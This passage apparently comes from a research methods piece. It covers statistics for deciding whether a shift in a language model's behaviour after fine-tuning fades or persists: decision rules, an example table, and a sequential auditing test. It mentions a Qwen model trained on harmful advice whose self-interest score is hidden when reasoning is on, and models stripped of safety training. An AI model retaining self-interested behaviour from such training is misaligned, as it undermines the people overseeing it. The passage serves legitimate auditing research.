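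None of these changes was statistically significant, but only the first result rules out a change of 5 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions. But Kaplan calculated these figures after the experiments and had not formally fixed the 5-point margin beforehand. The bound in the first row also doesn't account for differences between servers, which moved scores by up to about 3 points, so both arms of a comparison should run on the same server.

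A precise measurement in one setting can miss a change that appears in another. When Kaplan switched off reasoning in the Qwen model trained on 75 percent harmful advice, its self-interest score was 30.4 points below that of its twin. Anyone who tested the model only with reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful round had almost no lasting effect. High scores can also hide changes. With reasoning on, a judge gave 97 percent of the twin's replies the top mark on a seven-point scale, which left almost no room to detect improvement.

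### Rules to fix in advance

Before the first run, the researcher chooses the main score, the horizon H and the smallest remaining difference that matters, δ. If there is no clear difference just after the disturbance, there is no shock to track. Otherwise, the researcher uses the 90 percent interval for the difference at H to judge whether the shock faded or lasted.

- **Fades:** the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.
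- **Lasts to horizon H:** the whole interval lies beyond δ, in the same direction as the original effect.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes δ or −δ.

If the whole interval lies beyond δ in the opposite direction, the effect has reversed, which is worth reporting separately. With a standard deviation of 0.8 and 1,000 independent responses per arm, the interval extends about 0.06 either side of the estimate, compared with a δ of 0.1.

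| Estimated difference at H | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Fades |
| 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 | Undecided |
| 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.28 | Lasts to horizon H |

The middle result is undecided under these rules because the true difference could be too small to matter, even though it differs significantly from zero and many papers would report it as a lasting effect. The verdict "fades" means only that the difference has fallen below δ, and a smaller difference could still be permanent. If the effect has vanished completely, 1,000 responses per arm give a 75 percent chance of the verdict "fades", and about 1,100 give an 80 percent chance.

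Adding runs after an undecided result and rechecking each time increases the risk of a false verdict. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that researchers can check at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim that two models differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The stake starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with each batch of answers. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often researchers check. With the tolerance set to zero, the test usually detected models whose safety training the researchers had removed, often after a few hundred prompts.

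A forked experiment could use this test to show that a difference lasts to horizon H, as long as the tolerance matches δ. The test cannot show that the difference has faded, because a stake that stays below 20 may only mean that more data is needed. To show fading, the researcher still has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test whose null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds δ.
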